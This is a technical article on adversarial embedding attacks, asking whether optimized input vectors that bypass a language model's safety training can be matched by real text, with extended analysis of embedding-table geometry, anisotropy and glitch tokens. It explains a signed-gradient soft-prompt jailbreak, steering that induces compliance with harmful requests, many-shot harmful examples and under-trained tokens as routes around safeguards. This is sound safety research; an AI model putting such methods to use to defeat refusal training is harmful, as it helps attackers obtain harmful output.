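# How far adversarial embeddings lie from real tokens, and whether text can reach them

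## Tokens, embeddings and what it means for text to reach a vector

An adversarial embedding is an input vector tuned by calculation to push a language model into behaviour its developers tried to train away. A language model computes on vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. Text becomes vectors only through a fixed table, which has one entry for each piece of text in the model's vocabulary. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can bypass the table and feed in any vector. This raises the questions of how far adversarial embeddings lie from the table's entries and whether any text could have the same effect.

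### From text to a matrix

The first stage is the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always yields the same sequence of tokens. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the word "the" is a single token, number 1169.

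The second stage is the embedding table, a matrix with V rows (one per token in the vocabulary) and d columns. Token number i gets row i. Among open models, Llama 3 70B has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers, and Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 rows of 5,376 (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). Training sets the table's entries along with the model's other weights, and they stay fixed afterwards.

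A text of n tokens therefore becomes an n × d matrix, with one row per token. The transformer, the network that computes the model's output, takes this matrix as its input. The model also needs information about word order. Some models add a position vector to each row and others handle position separately. Either way, the position information depends only on a row's place in the sequence, so it is the same for typed and optimized inputs.

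### Choosing tokens and choosing numbers

A text attack chooses n tokens from a vocabulary of V. An embedding attack chooses n vectors of d numbers each, which don't have to match any row of the embedding table. For twenty positions in Llama 3 70B, a text attack makes twenty choices from the vocabulary, while an embedding attack can freely adjust 163,840 numbers. The discreteness of tokens matters more than this difference in size, because a search over text has to jump from one token to another, while an embedding attack can change its numbers gradually by gradient descent.

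The technique began as a way to adapt a model to a task without retraining the whole model. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze Google's T5 model, placed a few vectors in front of the embedded text, and trained only those vectors. This sequence of trained vectors is called a soft prompt. For the largest T5, a soft prompt of five vectors had 20,480 numbers, while a fully retrained copy of the model had 11 billion.

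Any text prompt is a special case of a soft prompt, since the free vectors can take the value of any row in the embedding table. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) concluded that the best result from free input vectors is an upper bound on what optimized text can achieve. Strictly, this holds for prompts of the same length and objective. But experiments in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) showed that soft prompts remove only part of the constraint that token inputs put on a model's internal state. A model pretrained to predict flips of coins with uniformly random bias could not adapt optimally to a mixture of two coins, even with free vectors.

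Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, turned the same freedom against safety training, and a fuller account followed from Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*. The attacker takes a request the model would normally refuse and writes down the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is a guide". The weights stay frozen. After the embedded request the attacker appends some free vectors, which start out as the embeddings of exclamation marks, and then repeats one update:

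e_(t+1) = e_t − α · sign( ∇L( F(x ‖ e_t), y ) )

Here x is the embedded request, e_t the free vectors after t steps, ‖ joins the two, F is the model and y the target reply. The loss L is large when the model gives the target a low probability. For each number in e, the sign of the gradient ∇L gives the direction that would raise the loss. The update moves the numbers at all positions at once, each by a fixed amount α in the opposite direction, regardless of the gradient's size. In the 2023 experiments, attacks without taking the sign needed about ten times as many iterations.

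The attack exploits the fact that a chat model usually complies with a request once its reply has opened with agreement. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the 2023 attack triggered the target opening for every request in its test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes.

The procedure does not penalise distance from real tokens, so only the number and size of the steps limit how far an embedding can move. The 2024 experiments on harmful requests used 200 steps of 0.001, so no coordinate could move by more than 0.2. Whether that is a large change depends on the scale of the entries in the embedding table. The resulting vectors are, in the words of the 2023 paper, "out-of-distribution embeddings that do not correspond to words".

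It is unclear how much such a result matters for a model that accepts only text. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of models that grade reasoning step by step, switches from vectors to tokens, remarking that "continuous embeddings do not appear in real-world settings." If some text has the same effect as the optimized vectors, the embedding attack has found, with little compute, a weakness that any user could exploit. Otherwise, only people with access to the model's internals can exploit it.

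Both situations seem to occur. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studied steering, a related intervention that adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, the vectors it holds at layers after the input. Steering made Llama 3 8B Instruct comply with 99% of 572 harmful requests, and making the reply begin with "Here" worked on 93%. On a version of the same model hardened by adversarial training, steering still succeeded 91% of the time, while the "Here" trick never did. This shows that changing a model's behavior through its internal vectors is poor evidence that text can do the same, though one failed trick does not rule out every other text.

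### Four standards

People who say that text can, or cannot, "reach" an optimized input may mean quite different things. From strictest to most lenient:

1. The same vectors: some text produces exactly these rows, in this order. Such an input is exactly realizable.
2. Nearby vectors: each row lies within a chosen distance of some token embedding, and those tokens in that order are what some text produces.
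3. Nearly the same activations: some text, perhaps with quite different wording and length, brings the model to almost the same internal state at the layer and positions of interest.
4. Nearly the same behaviour: some text makes the model respond in almost the same way, whatever happens inside. Such an input is functionally realizable.

The order ranks the standards by strictness, but meeting a stricter standard does not guarantee meeting a looser one, because a network can amplify a small difference at its input into a large one at its output.

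Text generally can't reproduce optimized vectors exactly, because it can produce only finitely many inputs. With V tokens and a maximum length of K, there are at most V + V² + … + V^K of them, and a finite set of points has zero volume in a space of real numbers. Nothing in gradient descent makes it stop at one of these points. In the attack above, the free vectors start as the embeddings of exclamation marks, but after the first update they no longer match any token's embedding.

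Exact matches remain very unlikely even though embeddings have finite precision. A row of 8,192 numbers stored in 16 bits each has 2^131,072 possible values, and the embedding table of Llama 3 70B contains only about 2^17 of them. Under this standard, text can therefore reach practically no optimized input, even one that a user could imitate well in words.

Requiring exact equality deeper inside the model fails for the same reason. Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering, because the finitely many prompts leave "holes" everywhere between their activations. They leave to future work how close a prompt's activations might come to the steered ones, which is the question in dispute.

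The word "nearly" is needed for a second reason. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, both at random initialization and after any finite number of training steps. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embedding rows. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to output distributions. An exact test would therefore treat even two paraphrases of the same question as failing to match. Any usable standard for activations or behaviour needs a tolerance, and the answer will depend on the tolerance chosen.

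### The round trip through text

Text may be unable to produce a matrix even when every row comes from the embedding table, because the tokenizer produces only some sequences of tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the tokenizer as two functions, one that encodes text into tokens and one that decodes tokens into text. Encoding a text and then decoding it always returns the original, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result can give a different sequence. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the tokens "th" and "e" (numbers 400 and 68) decode to "the", which the tokenizer encodes as the single token 1169. Similarly, "Th" and "ing" decode to "Thing", which it encodes as "T" and "hing". Vieira and colleagues call a sequence canonical if decoding and re-encoding it returns the same sequence, and the canonical share of all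 sequences shrinks exponentially with length.

So when an attack has to be delivered as text, decoding its tokens and tokenizing the result must also return the same sequence. It is safest to check this on the whole input, since a token at the end of the request can merge with one at the start of the attack.

Some embedding rows fail the same test even on their own. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) applied it token by token and found over 200 unreachable tokens in the tokenizer of OLMo, an open model, all of them combinations of spaces and line breaks. Special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of an input, can also be unreachable, because software strips or splits them when they appear in a user's text.

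The condition matters partly because models can still work on non-canonical sequences. Zheng and colleagues randomly re-split the text of 20 benchmarks into tokens, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average. Someone who can submit token IDs directly therefore has many more working inputs than someone who can only submit text.

### A table of four tokens

A toy example shows how a vector can meet one standard but not another. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, each with a two-number embedding: "a" at (2, 0), "b" at (0, 2), "ab" at (2, 2) and "c" at (−2, 0). A vector counts as nearby if it lies within 0.5 of a token's embedding. Suppose also that the first layer only rescales each vector to length 1, and that two activations match if they lie within 0.2 of each other.

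| Vector | Same as a row? | Near a row? | Nearly the same activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | yes, "a" | yes | yes |
| (2.3, 0.1) | no | yes, 0.32 from "a" | yes, 0.04 from "a" |
| (6, 0) | no | no, 4 from "a" | yes, identical to "a" |
| (2, −2) | no | no, 2 from "a" | no, 0.77 from "a" |

The vector (6, 0) is far from every token, yet this layer gives the same output for it as for "a". Real transformers contain similar rescaling steps, but they also carry the unscaled vector forward by another route, so the two vectors would not be fully interchangeable. The toy example also has a round-trip failure. If the tokenizer merges "a" followed by "b" into "ab", no text produces the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), even though both rows are token embeddings.

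A vector's *nearest* token need not be close to it. The token "a" is nearest to all three vectors that match no row in the table, but two of them are not near it. In the experiments of *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), perturbed embeddings moved measurably while their nearest token, by cosine similarity, stayed the same. This result shows which token is closest, but not how close it is or whether the model treats the perturbed embedding and that token's embedding alike.

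### When activations and behaviour disagree

Coordinates alone can't show whether text meets the behaviour standard, because behaviour depends on the whole network. When Mishra and colleagues replaced steered activations with those of the nearest tokens, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which drew the ordinary, unsteered reply. They also tried to imitate steering with text by putting up to 64 examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before a request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added. A user with bad intentions could therefore get roughly the same result from text without matching the steered activations.

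For questions about misuse, functional realizability seems to be the standard that matters. It is also the hardest to define, because someone has to decide whether the match must cover one reply, the replies to a whole set of requests, or the full distribution over next tokens.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix a model and a set of queries with desired answers, and ask whether some text prompt of bounded length brings the average loss below a given threshold. They prove that for certain sets of queries, no fixed model can be steered to every possible set of answers this way. Soft prompts, by contrast, can make suitable models memorise any finite dataset. Attackers usually want one kind of answer, so this limit on text may never affect them.

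Deciding whether a suitable text prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer, so no fast general algorithm for it is known. This is a worst-case result, and searches for adversarial text often succeed on real models. However, a failed search alone does not show that no such text exists.

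## Describing where the token embeddings lie

In the toy example above, a vector counted as near a token if it lay within 0.5 of it. For a real model, the threshold has to come from the embedding table itself, because tables differ in scale. A distance of 0.5 can be a third of the usual distance between two tokens in one model and negligible in another. So it makes sense to measure the table before looking at any attack.

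### What to measure

Write e_i for the embedding of token i, with V tokens and d numbers in each embedding.

| Measurement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Norm (length) of a token embedding | ‖e_i‖ = √(e_i1² + … + e_id²) |
| Centroid | μ = (1/V) Σ e_i |
| Relative offset | ‖μ‖ divided by the average of ‖e_i‖ |
| Raw cosine of two tokens | e_i · e_j / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_j‖) |
| Centred cosine of two tokens | the same, with e_i − μ and e_j − μ in place of e_i and e_j |
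| Nearest-neighbour distance | the smallest ‖e_i − e_j‖ over all j ≠ i |
| Share of variance on principal component k | λ_k / (λ_1 + … + λ_d), where the λ are the eigenvalues of (1/V) Σ (e_i − μ)(e_i − μ)ᵀ |
| Local dimension at a token | slope of log N_i(r) against log r, where N_i(r) counts the tokens within distance r of e_i |

Principal components are the directions along which the centred cloud of embeddings spreads most, in descending order. If a few of them carry most of the variance, the cloud is nearly flat. Local dimension measures how the embeddings spread around a single token, using the slope of neighbour count against radius on a log-log plot. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if they lie along a line (slope 1) and quadruples it if they lie on a sheet (slope 2).

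Raw cosines are misleading when the centroid is far from the origin, because all the embeddings then share a large component. Shravan (2026) found in *Kronecker Embeddings* that without centring, related and unrelated words both get high cosines and the gap between them disappears. The average centred cosine is close to zero for any embedding table because the centred vectors sum to zero, so the useful information is in the spread of the centred cosines and their values for particular pairs.

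Finding nearest-neighbour distances requires a full search, because a random sample of pairs will miss most of the close ones. Across six language models, Shravan found that about half of a word's five nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, all five nearest neighbours of "run" were such variants. A very small nearest-neighbour distance may therefore only separate two forms of the same word, such as "run" and "Run".

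### GPT-J as a worked example

GPT-J is an open model with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding. Its embedding table has 50,400 rows, but the extra rows are padding and should be excluded from averages. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) found that the embeddings had norms close to 2. Their centroid had a norm of 1.718, and their average distance from it was 1.003. In a sample of 10 million pairs, the distance between two tokens averaged 1.419, with a minimum of 0.043 and a maximum of 1.752.

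A very simple model reproduces these figures. Suppose each embedding is the centroid plus a residual of length 1.003, and that the residuals are at right angles to the centroid and to each other. Pythagoras then gives:

- norm: √(1.718² + 1.003²) = 1.99
- raw cosine of two tokens: 1.718² / 1.99² = 0.75
- centred cosine of two tokens: 0
- distance between two tokens: √(1.003² + 1.003²) = 1.418

Right angles are a reasonable assumption here, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of around 0.016. Two unrelated GPT-J tokens therefore have a very high raw cosine but a centred cosine near zero.

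Part of this agreement would hold for any set of points. The average squared norm always equals the squared norm of the centroid plus the average squared distance to the centroid, and the average squared distance between two points is always twice the latter. The evidence for near-orthogonal residuals is instead that the distributions are narrow. If the tokens fell into a few tight clusters, the pairwise distances would split into short ones and long ones.

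In the original post, mwatkins concluded that the embeddings lie in a doughnut-like region, the intersection of a thin shell around the origin and another around the centroid. Commenters corrected this. One of them, leogao, drew 10,000 points from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, shifted every coordinate by 3, and got the same two "shells", one of radius about 100 around the origin and a much smaller one around the centroid. In high dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian's mass lies at almost the same distance from its centre, and Carl Feynman pointed out that the same is true of distances from any other point. There are therefore infinitely many such shells, and the two in the post are not special. mwatkins accepted the correction and added a note to the post.

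The correction explains the shells, but a single round Gaussian is still too simple a model. In 4,096 dimensions, its distances to the centroid would vary by only about 1%, so almost no tokens would fall outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05. The post lists roughly 500 tokens beyond 1.1 and 1,000 closer than 0.9, some as close as 0.06. The correction also doesn't explain why the centroid is so far from the origin, which another commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, found the surprising part. The average of 50,257 random vectors of length 2 would have a norm of about 0.009, while the centroid's norm is 1.718.

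### What vector length means to the model

Joseph Miller objected in the same comments that the analysis ignored layer normalization, a rescaling step that transformers apply to a vector before computing with it:

LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − m) / s + b

Here m is the average of the numbers in x, s is their standard deviation, g and b are trained vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying x by ten also multiplies m and s by ten, so the result does not change, except for a slight effect from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many recent models use a variant that does not subtract m, and scaling x leaves its result unchanged in the same way.

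In the usual design, each block of the network adds its output to an unnormalized running vector, so x becomes x + f(LN(x)). If x is ten times as long, f(LN(x)) stays the same but changes the direction of the running vector only about a tenth as much. A longer input embedding therefore persists more strongly as the layers add to it. In GPT-J, an optimized embedding of norm 20 that points in exactly the same direction as a token embedding would be 18 units from it but would give the first block the same normalized input. Any report of drift should include both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, because Euclidean distance alone would exaggerate the difference at the first block and cosine similarity alone would miss the effect of length on later blocks.

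Layer normalization does not remove the common offset, because the mean it subtracts, m, is an average over the numbers in one vector, whereas the centroid is an average over tokens. Later weights can cancel the offset, but the model has to learn to do this.

### Comparing models of different scale

Shravan compared the input embedding tables of six models and concluded that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model. Anisotropy is the concentration of vectors around a few directions, and Shravan measured this by the norm of the centroid. The last column below is the square root of the average raw cosine. That average equals the squared length of the mean embedding after rescaling each embedding to length 1, so its square root approximates the relative offset when the embeddings' norms are similar.

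| Model | Centroid norm | Average raw cosine | Approximate relative offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The factor of 60 compares 21.99 with Llama's 0.35 and leaves out SmolLM2 because it is the smallest and least-trained model. With SmolLM2 included, the factor is ten. More importantly, a centroid norm is hard to interpret unless it is divided by the length of the embeddings. GPT-OSS-120B has a huge centroid norm but a low average cosine, most likely because its embeddings are very long, with norms of perhaps 100. It ranks fourth of the six models by cosine. SmolLM2 is the most anisotropic model in the set, but GPT-J, with a relative offset of about 0.86, is more anisotropic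 than any of them.

### Why token embeddings share a direction

The oldest explanation for why token embeddings crowd together is based on how the output vectors are trained. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activation h by an output vector w_i for each token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities p_i. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is (p_i − 1)h for the correct token and p_i·h for every other token, so each training step moves the correct token's vector towards h and all the others away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes its vector away from h, and the vectors of all rare tokens are pushed in much the same way. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) credits Gao and colleagues (2019) with first describing this crowding, and Biś and colleagues (2021)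 with tracing it to a shared shift that leaves the vectors spread almost evenly around their centroid.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the role of rare tokens directly. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and scored the evenness of its table with

I(W) = min Z(a) / max Z(a), where Z(a) = Σ exp(a · w_i)

and a runs over the eigenvectors of WᵀW. A score of 1 means that no direction stands out. With ordinary training the table scored 0.29. When they froze the rarest 20% of tokens at their starting values, it scored 0.74, and even the frequent tokens became more evenly spread. Freezing made predictions of the rare tokens much worse, as one would expect. The authors then split the gradient and found that the damage came mainly from the part that pushes rare tokens away from contexts in which the right answer is a common token.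 Damping mostly that part raised the score from 0.38 to 0.81 in a further experiment, at no cost in overall prediction error.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argue that this account is incomplete. The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients over the whole vocabulary sum to zero, and plain gradient descent never moves the centroid. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. That estimate is small for rare tokens, so Adam scales up their updates. The updates then no longer sum to zero, and the centroid drifts.

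Their remedy, Coupled Adam, uses one estimate for the whole vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it cut the relative offset from 0.82 to 0.03. In their largest run, with 2.6 billion parameters, the offset fell only from 0.41 to 0.14. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) extends the argument to other optimizers. It proves that some preserve the average output vector exactly and derives how far the others move it at each step. It also shows why training does not correct the drift. If the output table is separate and has no weight decay, adding one vector to all its rows changes every score equally, so the probabilities stay the same.

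All of this concerns output vectors, while an embedding attack works on input vectors. Only models with weight tying use the same table for both. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one tied and one with separate tables. After the best linear alignment, the tied table was closer to the separate output table (average cosine 0.72) than to the separate input table (0.53). Early in a tied training run, about 70% of the gradient came from the output side.

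Lopardo and colleagues also multiplied the input gradients by five, which moved the tied table slightly in the predicted direction, raising its cosine with the separate input table from 0.216 to 0.222. The separate input table changed little early in training. After 20 billion tokens, its norms were still between about 0.8 and 1.0, close to where they started, whereas norms in the tied table depended strongly on token frequency.

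*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) attributes the drift to the output side. If so, input tables that are separate from the output tables should be close to centred. In the comparison above, DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B fit this prediction, since they have separate tables and the lowest cosines. GPT-J does not, because it also has separate tables but its input table has the largest offset of all. That offset must have some other cause, and GPT-J's rarely trained tokens offer a clue to it.

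### The input table and later activations

The third explanation is that the transformer architecture itself causes anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, reasoned that if rare tokens were the whole cause, models that read characters or bytes should have almost no anisotropy. They measured the average cosine between activations and found high values in at least one layer of every character-based model they tested. Speech models had averages of at least 0.2 in every layer. Of the four vision transformers, two were anisotropic in some layers and two had low cosines throughout. Most of the convolutional vision models, which use an older technique for processing images, were not anisotropic.

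The proposed mechanism involves self-attention, the step in which each position draws information from others according to how well a "query" vector matches a "key" vector. During training, the average query and the average key drift along a common line, in the same or opposite directions. This makes their products larger and lets attention concentrate on a few positions. The title somewhat overstates the findings, since half of the vision transformers did not show the effect.

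This evidence is about activations, so it does not contradict the optimizer explanation of the input embedding table. A model could have a well-centred input table and strongly anisotropic activations one layer later. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that cosine similarity in Llama models rises sharply at the second layer and then falls.

Many papers that report a model's "anisotropy" measure it on activations. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), for instance, samples 1,000 pairs of words in context and averages their cosine similarities over all eight layers of a small model. Such a figure can't show whether an optimized input vector is unusual, because it describes vectors the model has already processed.

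### Is there a token manifold?

People who describe attacks as leaving "the token manifold" assume that token embeddings lie on or near a smooth surface. A manifold is a space that looks flat close up and has the same number of dimensions around every point, like the surface of a ball. A finite set of token embeddings can't be such a surface, but it could look like a sample of points from one.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the manifold hypothesis separately for each token. They counted the token's neighbours within a growing radius and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. On a manifold without sharp curvature, the plot should be a straight line at small radii, with a slope equal to the manifold's dimension. They rejected the hypothesis for a token if the slope changed significantly, at a threshold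 of 0.001. They also tested a looser structure called a fiber bundle, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but not to rise.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

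The looser hypothesis failed at a handful of tokens in GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral and at none in Pythia.

The test rejects roughly one token in a thousand, but with a threshold of 0.001 and no correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in each of GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models. Robinson and colleagues say the smallest p-values account for multiple testing, but it is less clear whether the counts do. Those p-values, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, are too low to be due to chance even among 50,000 tests. So each model very probably has some irregular tokens, though perhaps fewer than the table lists. A rejection can also mean that the surface exists but curves sharply, and passing the test is not evidence that the surface is smooth at that token.

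The variation in dimension is stronger evidence against a single manifold. In Pythia, a quarter of tokens have a small-radius dimension of 2 or less, and another quarter have 235 or more. At small radii, most of Llemma's tokens have an estimated dimension of 4,096, the same as the whole space, so there is no lower-dimensional surface nearby for a vector to leave. At larger radii, the same tokens appear to lie close to a structure of about 11 dimensions. Whether a perturbed vector is "off the manifold" can therefore depend on the radius used.

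Optimized embeddings can still be much farther from every token than tokens are from one another. But a claim that they are "off-manifold" needs to specify the measurement used, such as nearest-token distance compared with the distances between tokens, or the share of a vector that lies outside the leading principal components. Without such a definition, "off-manifold" means little more than that the vector is not in the embedding table, which is true of almost every vector. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they leave the experiments to future work.

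### Rarely trained tokens

Some real tokens have embeddings in odd places because they rarely appeared in the model's training data. A tokenizer's vocabulary usually comes from different text than the model's training data, so it can contain strings that almost never occur in that data. Land and Bartolo call these tokens under-trained, and reserve "untrained" for those with clear signs of never having occurred in the training data. They find candidates using the embedding weights and the tokenizer's configuration. Many such tokens produce strange behaviour and are called glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how seven models responded to 7,895 of them.

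The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-J, several GPT-3 models and early ChatGPT failed when users asked them to repeat it. In GPT-J's embedding table, it is among the tokens closest to the centroid. According to mwatkins, glitch tokens make up most of the tokens unusually near the centroid and most of those unusually far from it. The prevailing explanation is that training barely moved these tokens' embeddings from their random starting points.

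That explanation does not fully account for where GPT-J's glitch tokens lie. In a separate input table, a token that never appears receives no gradient, so its embedding should stay where it started or shrink towards the origin. Random starting points normally surround the origin, yet the glitch tokens surround a centroid 1.7 units from it. Xiao noted in a developer forum question, *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?*, that GPT-J's original code gives the embedding layer a bias, a single trained vector added to every token's embedding, and that the widely used conversion has no such parameter. If the conversion added the bias to each row of the table, all the embeddings would shift by that vector, and barely trained tokens would end up close to it, near the centroid. This is a conjecture, but it would explain both the glitch tokens' position and GPT-J's large offset, and anyone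 with the original weights could check it.

Tokens near the centroid also distort nearest-token searches. They are about 1.0 from a typical GPT-J token, while typical tokens are 1.42 from each other, so these central tokens are the nearest neighbours of many vectors unrelated to them.

Text may still be able to produce a vector in an unusual position, because users can type some of the under-trained tokens that lie in such positions. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could use these tokens to get around a model's safeguards. Under-trained tokens also widen the range of values that count as normal. If the threshold for a suspicious norm or centroid distance is the most extreme token in the table, a few dozen strings that the model barely trained on will set it. Percentiles, computed with and without the under-trained tokens, are a safer basis.

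## Estimating how much of the space text can use

GPT-J's 50,257 token embeddings are a tiny fraction of the vectors its first layer will accept, so an optimized vector almost certainly lies in a part of the space that contains no tokens. It is easy to calculate how empty the space is, but neither a count nor a volume can show whether vectors in the empty part have effects that no text has. Those calculations therefore can't establish that an optimized vector does something text cannot do.

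### Counting bits

Choosing one token from GPT-J's vocabulary takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. Choosing a free vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, as many as a text of about 4,200 tokens. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, turned this comparison into an upper limit on L, the number of output tokens that one vector can determine:

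L ≤ d · b / log₂ V

Here b is the number of bits used to store each number. A model that always picks its most probable next token gives one continuation per input, so it can't produce more distinct continuations than it has inputs. There are V^L possible continuations of length L.

The same reasoning applies to text. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any model and query, prompts sufficiently shorter than the answer can't produce every answer, because there are fewer such prompts than answers. Accepting imperfect matches barely helps. If a prompt counts as producing any answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%, it can produce at most 100 answers, since the probabilities sum to 1. So 20-token prompts can't produce all 30-token answers in any model with GPT-J's vocabulary.

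### Counting directions

Sparseness can also mean that few directions in the space point anywhere near a token. Pick a direction at random in d dimensions. The probability that its cosine with one given vector is at least c is no more than exp(−dc²/2), so the share of directions that close to any of V tokens is at most

V · exp(−dc²/2)

For a cosine of 0.5, the bound becomes V · exp(−d/8). For GPT-J, this is 50,257 × exp(−512), or about 10⁻²¹⁸. The bound is loose, and the exact share is at most about 10⁻²⁵³. The bound is this small almost entirely because of the number of dimensions. A vocabulary a thousand times larger would raise it only to 10⁻²¹⁵, while a model with 512 numbers per embedding and a similar vocabulary has a bound of about 10⁻²³.

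More lenient thresholds change the estimate little. At least 90% of random directions in GPT-J's embedding space have no token with a cosine similarity of 0.08 or more, and fewer than one in 10,000 have a token at 0.1 or more. An optimized vector with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to some token is therefore closer to the embedding table than expected by chance. The result is similar for distance. Inside a ball of radius 1, balls of radius 0.99 around 50,257 points would together fill less than 10⁻¹³ of the volume.

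If almost any definition of "near" gives a negligible share, that is as much a weakness of the volume argument as a strength, because the share can't help separate the vectors that text could imitate from those it could not.

### Why volume is a poor guide

The calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely, but this isn't true of any attack. For example, adding a random residual of typical length, about 1.0, to GPT-J's centroid gives a vector that has a cosine of about 0.75 with nearly every token, because the vector and the tokens share the centroid as an offset. Almost all vectors built this way pass the test, while only a fraction 10⁻²¹⁸ of uniformly random directions in the same 4,096 dimensions do.

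The d in the formula should also count only the dimensions along which the vectors vary. With GPT-J's vocabulary, the bound for a cosine of 0.5 exceeds 1, and so rules nothing out, once d falls below about 87. Robinson and colleagues' two median local dimensions for Pythia 6.9B, 108 and 5, fall on either side of 87. The comparison is rough because local dimension is not the dimension of a flat subspace, but it shows how much the answer depends on a number that nobody knows well.

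Optimizers explore very little of the space. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) optimized a single vector until a frozen model reproduced the first token of a text, then the first two, and so on, starting each stage from the previous solution. In spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, 30 to 100 principal components explained 99% of the variance along the optimization path. Yet runs from the same starting point with different learning rates ended at equally good solutions that were far apart and nearly at right angles, so the vectors that work are spread more widely than a single path shows.

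Kuratov and colleagues had already seen this scatter when they encoded the same 64-token text several times from different random starts. The solutions almost never had a cosine above 0.8 with each other, and many were no more alike than solutions for different texts. Vectors on the straight line between two solutions reproduced the text with errors. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two free vectors and a single pass through the model. They searched for curved paths instead and concluded that the solutions for a text form connected regions. Since so many vectors produce the same output, the 2^65,536 possible values of a GPT-J vector correspond to far fewer behaviours. A text could imitate a behaviour by matching the effect of any of the many vectors that produce it, though there is no guarantee that any text does.

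Each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by V, and about 4,200 tokens carry as many bits as one free GPT-J vector. However long the text is, the input vector at each position is still one of the same V rows. But from the first attention layer onwards, a position's activation also depends on all the tokens before it, so text can vary that activation in far more ways than it can vary the input row.

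However, more text does not always give more control. Yu and colleagues prove that when the answer is long enough relative to the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average loss per token, because its influence fades as the answer grows. When the prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives an answer almost the same probability for any two queries of equal length that end in the same token. Both results apply at sufficiently extreme lengths, and Yu and colleagues give no figure for where a given model reaches them. For some models and tasks, prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's avoid both problems.

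### Fort's measurements

Counting gives upper limits, and a model may fall well short of them. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) measured how much output an attacker can dictate by controlling either vectors or tokens.

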